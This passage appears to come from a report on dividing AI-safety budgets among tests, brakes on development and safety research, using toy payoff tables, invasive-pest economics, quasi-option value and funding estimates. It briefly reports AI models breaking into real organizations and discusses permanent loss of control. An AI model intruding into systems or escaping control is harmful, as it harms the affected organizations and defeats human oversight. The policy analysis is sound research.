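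He accepts that these drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the benefits of the available forms of restraint, even when AI still poses a significant risk. But he objects to critics who admit that humanity might need to slow down to survive and still reject every serious attempt to do so. He also disagrees with advocates who would give up on technical safety work and put almost everything into restraint. He thinks serious work on making AI safe, especially AI systems that can do safety research themselves, is worth the effort even if the problem turns out to be hard.

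## How to divide the budget among the three

Carlsmith's disagreement with people who would put almost everything into restraint is partly about how to divide a budget. So far in the running example, we have valued foresight, brakes and steering mostly one at a time. Combining them shows how much each is worth to a developer that already has the others.

### The three tools together

Suppose that brakes let the developer choose the level of development, and that without them development continues to level 0.6 whatever anyone learns. A reliable test shows whether the threshold would lie above 0.6 without any safety research, and steering then raises the threshold by 0.1, wherever it lies. As before, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and a catastrophe scores zero.

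| Tools | Calculation | Expected payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.4/0.8 | 0.300 | 50% |
| Brakes | 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 | 0.3125 | 37.5% |
| Test | Same as none | 0.300 | 50% |
| Steering | 0.6 × 0.5/0.8 | 0.375 | 37.5% |
| Brakes and test | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.225 | 0.4125 | 12.5% |
| Brakes and steering | 0.55 × 0.55/0.8 | 0.378 | 31% |
| Test and steering | Same as steering | 0.375 | 37.5% |
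| All three | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.306 | 0.503 | 6% |

In the rows without a working test, the value is the level reached times the chance of surviving there. In the last row, a good test result means the threshold, after safety research, lies above 0.7, so the developer goes to 0.7. After a bad result, the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the best move is to 0.35, which is worth 0.306. The figures illustrate how the tools interact and are not estimates for real AI.

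The test and brakes are what economists call complements, meaning that each is more valuable when the developer has the other. The test adds nothing by itself and brakes add only 0.0125, but together they add 0.1125, because the developer needs the test to know where to stop and brakes to act on the result. Steering adds 0.075 by itself, because it makes level 0.6 safer for a developer that is going there anyway. It adds slightly more, 0.091, for a developer that already has brakes and a test.

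Brakes look weak on their own partly because, in this example, the best stopping point of 0.5 is close to where development would end up anyway, and a catastrophe only forfeits the payoff. If a catastrophe instead scored −1 per period, a developer with no tools would have an expected payoff of −0.2. Brakes alone would raise this to 0.2 by letting the developer stay at its safe level, while steering alone would raise it only to zero. The test would still be worth nothing without brakes.

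But foresight can help a developer without brakes if it shows which failure safety research should target. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of failure, and research moves the threshold only if it addresses the right one. A developer that has to guess expects 0.3375, the average of 0.375 for a right guess and 0.300 for a wrong one. A test that identifies the right kind raises this to 0.375. With ten equally likely kinds, guessing yields only 0.3075, and the same test adds almost twice as much as it does with two. A developer that can't stop should therefore spend more of its foresight budget on finding out what could go wrong and less on finding out how close the danger is.

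The example also treats safety research as instantaneous, so it leaves out the extra time that brakes can give researchers. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause with no learning lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Moving some of the customers' compute to safety research, without slowing down, lowered it by 24 points. A year's pause with the freed compute going to safety research lowered it by 60 points, although that policy also used more compute for research. When research takes months, brakes and steering are strong complements too.

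### Where the next unit of effort should go

If the last million dollars spent on tests does less good than another million would do in safety research, moving a million from tests to research improves the division. The best division is one that no such move can improve. In that division, the last million spent on each funded tool does the same amount of good, and a tool gets nothing if even its first million would do less good than that.

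Agencies that fight invasive pests often rank projects by their average ratio of benefits to costs and fund the winner in full. Kompas, Chu and colleagues (2019) criticize this practice in *Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures*. Suppose the first $10 million of safety research brings $50 million in benefits and the second brings $10 million, while the first $10 million of testing brings $25 million. Research has the better average over $20 million, but spending the full $20 million on it yields $60 million in benefits, while splitting the money evenly yields $75 million.

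When tools are complements, choosing them one at a time can also lead to a worse package. Suppose each tool costs one unit and the budget is two. In the table, the best first purchase is steering and the best addition to it is brakes, for a payoff of 0.378. But buying brakes and a test gives a payoff of 0.4125. A planner therefore has to compare whole packages as well as single purchases.

The developer could also spend both units on steering. This beats brakes and a test only if the second unit moves the threshold by more than 0.05, which is half of what the first unit moves it. In Gan's scenario, returns fall faster than that, because the second 5 percent of compute adds only about 41 percent as much to the speed of learning as the first.

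Complementarity is also the reason why the scarcest tool should often come first. Let b be the chance that the brakes work when the developer needs them, and q the chance that the test gives a result in time. Without steering, the expected payoff is

0.3 + 0.0125b + 0.1bq

Suppose a developer has good tests and poor brakes, with q at 0.8 and b at 0.2. Raising q to 0.9 adds 0.002, while raising b to 0.3 adds 0.009. The developer should improve its brakes unless each percentage point of improvement costs over four times as much as it does for tests. International agreements might well cost that much, so the weaker capability isn't always the better one to fund.

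The same reasoning applies when a lab chooses whether to take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. Gan finds that the better source depends on how much compute customers would receive once development was complete. If they would get less than 63.5 percent, capability research should contribute, because customers then lose little from a delay in completion. By Gan's reading of one leading lab's accounts for 2026, at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. On these figures, capability research should contribute even if customers could later use all of its compute. Taking the compute from capability research also slows development somewhat, at no extra cost.

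### What would change the division

We can see how the assumptions matter by giving the developer all three tools and then removing one. The table shows how much the expected payoff falls.

| Assumption | Loss without the test | Loss without brakes | Loss without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.091 |
| Threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Test misses one danger in five | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
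| Result comes too late one time in three | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Research moves thresholds by 0.05 | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.045 |
| Research moves thresholds by 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.188 |
| Brakes usable only half the time | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| Catastrophe scores −1 per period | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

These losses aren't budget shares, since the tools may differ in price, but they show which way each assumption pushes the division.

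A narrower prior favours brakes and steering, because the developer already knows part of what the test would show. The prior's level also matters. In the earlier release example, where a safe release was worth 10 units, the test is worth up to 6.4 units. It reaches that value for someone who puts the probability of danger at about 9 percent, where releasing and not releasing look about equally good. The test is worth nothing to someone who puts the probability below 1.2 percent or above 31 percent, because neither result would change their decision. People who are very worried should therefore spend on brakes, steering or a much better test.

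Test errors lower the value of brakes almost as much as they lower the value of the test, so when tests are error-prone, more of the budget goes to steering. If a catastrophe would be very severe, these errors can make the test worthless to a careful developer, as an earlier example showed. Making one test more reliable may then be better than adding several mediocre ones.

When a developer is slow to stop, the next unit of budget should go to stopping faster. In the earlier timing example, the developer had a safety margin of five months and needed one month for analysis and two to stop. If stopping takes four months instead, analysis and stopping use up the whole margin, and even continuous testing gives a warning only just in time. Testing more often can't make up for any further delay.

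The more productive safety research is, the stronger the case for steering, but an early pause also becomes more valuable because the lab learns more each month. If research achieves nothing, brakes still help against a fixed threshold but not against state hazard.

A short lead reduces the value of brakes and tests together, as the row with half-usable brakes shows, and favours steering, particularly methods that rivals will also adopt. A lead can also shrink during an agreed pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that everyone observes, in which a rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only about 5.7 months after two years of compliance. In the main case, an agreement could hold until a review in month 19 at the latest. Matched safety research moves that date to between months 25 and 26, so steering can extend the time that brakes remain usable.

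### Preventing, finding and removing pests

Invasive species pose a similar problem, and economists have studied it with better data. An agency can keep pests out, search for those that get in, or remove those that are found. In Kompas and colleagues' model, spending on prevention lengthens the average time between arrivals. After a pest arrives, the infestation grows exponentially. The chance of finding it rises with its size and with spending on searches, and the cost of removal is proportional to its size when found.

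The planner controls only prevention and searching directly, because removal costs depend on how early the agency finds the pest. Suppose an infestation grows by 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, and the discount rate is 3 percent. Removing it after five years costs about 3.9 times as much in present value as removing it on arrival, compared with about 1.7 times after two years. When an infestation grows faster than the discount rate, better searching always lowers the expected cost of removal.

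Agencies don't always get this balance right. In *Strategic planning of prevention and surveillance for emerging diseases and invasive species*, Wang, Hanley and colleagues (2025) applied a model of prevention and surveillance to chronic wasting disease in New York State deer. They estimate that the best strategy could detect the disease more than eight months earlier than current practice, with 22 percent fewer cases before detection. The best split between the two activities depends on the risk of introduction, the costs and the total budget.

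Kim, Lubowski and colleagues (2006) find in *Prevention or control* that, up to a point, it is efficient to spend a larger share of the budget on keeping an invasive species out before its first discovery than after. Once the species is present, controlling it becomes more urgent.

Some AI dangers have already reached the removal stage. Models have broken into real organizations, so developers should spend more on detecting and containing this kind of behaviour. But a permanent loss of control may have no removal stage. Search is valuable in that case only if it finds the danger before it first fully occurs, so the pest models are a limited guide to dividing the budget for AI.

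### What to start first

A tool's place in the sequence depends on both its value and how long it takes to build. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects better information should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step, such as developing a wilderness. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value".

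Suppose a brake takes a year to design and negotiate, which costs 1 unit, and then a year to build, which costs 3. There is a 20 percent chance that developers will need the brake in two years, in which case it will save 50 units. Evidence available after the first year will show whether they will need it.

| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Wait for the evidence before starting | 0 |
| Complete both stages whatever the evidence shows | 6 |
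| Do the first stage now and the second only if needed | 8.4 |

Waiting achieves nothing because the brake would then arrive a year late. Starting now and deciding later is worth 2.4 units more than committing to the whole project, and this difference is the quasi-option value. Cheap preparations with long delays are therefore worth funding early, even for people who doubt that anyone will use them. The same applies to difficult tests, since the AI Security Institute needed five months to prepare Zero Energy.

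Record-keeping is one preparation that AI companies could begin now. Under the scheme in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), companies would log how they use their compute, sort it into capability work and other work, and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat for verifying a slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. Companies and auditors would need time to find the weaknesses, which is a reason to start before anyone depends on the figures.

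The argument has two limits. First, waiting has quasi-option value only if it brings information. In the model with no warning, a developer that stands still learns nothing, so it has no reason to postpone its single move. Second, some measures for slowing down are hard to reverse. An agency with the power to stop AI systems may outlast the danger or misuse that power, so creating it can also close off options. Measures that expire unless lawmakers renew them would preserve more of the option value.

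### How much to spend in total

How large the budget should be is a separate question from how to divide it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a disease that carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

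Jones then models a society that can spend money for ten years to reduce a single risk of extinction. In the central case, the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only the interests of people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

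To test whether any spending is worthwhile, Jones multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of avoiding the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is approximately zero. The central case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing.

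The best amount to spend is highest when spending is moderately effective. Society should spend 7.2 percent of GDP a year if spending a full year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, and 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent. The best delay Bostrom found followed a similar pattern.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with widely varying assumptions:

| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of GDP | Simulations where zero is best | Simulations where at least 1% is best |
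|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk of 0 to 2%, only people now alive count | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| The same, with modest concern for future generations | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Initial risk of 0 to 10%, only people now alive count | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

The simulations strongly support spending more than a token amount, and Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world invests too little in AI safety. But the averages shouldn't serve as budget targets. Jones had to assume how effective spending is, just as Gan had to assume how productive safety research is. The model also assumes that society can turn any amount of money into safety, but only a limited number of people can do the research or run the tests. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, and a field that suddenly received that much would probably waste a lot of it.

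### Where the money goes now

Actual spending is far smaller, although nobody seems to publish a complete account. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, estimates grants by the main philanthropic funders. Its figures total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The digest describes many of these figures as best guesses and doesn't divide them between evaluation, safety research and governance.

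Individual programmes give some sense of scale. For evaluation, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, created in late 2023, that pays for work including tests of hacking and other dangerous abilities. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, runs on a $36 million grant. For governance, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Safety donors are also funding election campaigns, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races*, and that spending mostly supports slowing AI development.

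Companies probably spend more than these programmes, but much of that spending goes on compute. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development took three-quarters of a lab's compute, safety's share would be about 4.5 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in Gan's scenario. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence, and that a group led by Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

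Most published figures combine foresight with steering. Anthropic's 6 percent, for example, doesn't separate work on finding danger from work on reducing it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regularly measuring compute allocation, as well as how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure would separate more categories: 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for other research, 4 percent for systems that check for misuse, and the rest serving customers or idle. Applying the marginal rule would still require knowing whether the last unit of compute did more good in tests or in safeguards, which this disclosure wouldn't show.

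Another weakness of philanthropic money is that much of it comes from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan reports that as much as $40 billion a year in future giving depends on two stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed safety funding is to a crash in AI company valuations, and suspects that several major donors are heavily invested in AI. If a long pause caused such a crash, donors would have less money for safety research just when the pause had made time for it. One of Chen's commenters replies that safety funding might be much less necessary after a crash. That would be true if the crash came from AI failing to improve, but a deliberate pause would make research money more valuable. Donors who support slowing AI down therefore have reason to hold a reserve outside AI shares.

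### Conclusions that survive different priors

These results depend on invented numbers, so they can't justify an exact ratio between the three tools. The threshold might not be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and nobody knows how far a year of safety research would move it. In the earlier table, the loss from doing without steering ranges from 0.045 to 0.188, and its rank changes too.

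Whatever anyone believes about the threshold, a test is worth nothing if it can't change any decision, such as how far development goes or what safety research works on. The value of steering does depend on those beliefs. If development continues to 0.6, moving every threshold up by 0.1 gains 0.6 times the probability that the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Anyone who thinks it might lie in that range should value steering, even with no way to slow development. Someone who is sure it lies below 0.5 should value steering only if research could move the threshold by more than 0.1.

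Gan's dividing line for who should pay for safety research also stays the same, at 63.5 percent, whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent or 25 percent. The line does shift with other assumptions, such as how much a cut in research compute slows development. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by committing to fixed compute shares before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

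When no single prior is convincing, a planner can choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most an option could fall short of the best one available. The results below are from a small test of this rule on the eight cases in the earlier table, with a budget that covers two equally priced tools.

| Pair of tools | Largest regret | Case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes and test | 0.038 | Research moves thresholds by 0.2 |
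| Brakes and steering | 0.100 | Catastrophe scores −1 |
| Test and steering | 0.400 | Catastrophe scores −1 |

Brakes and a test are the best pair, or tie for best, in six of the eight cases. The exceptions are when research is very productive and when the brakes work only half the time. The ranking also depends on prices, and an industry-wide brake may cost far more than a research programme. A developer with only brakes and a test can find the edge of the safe range and stop there, but can't move that edge. If the threshold is low and the benefits lie well beyond it, only steering can make those benefits safe to reach.
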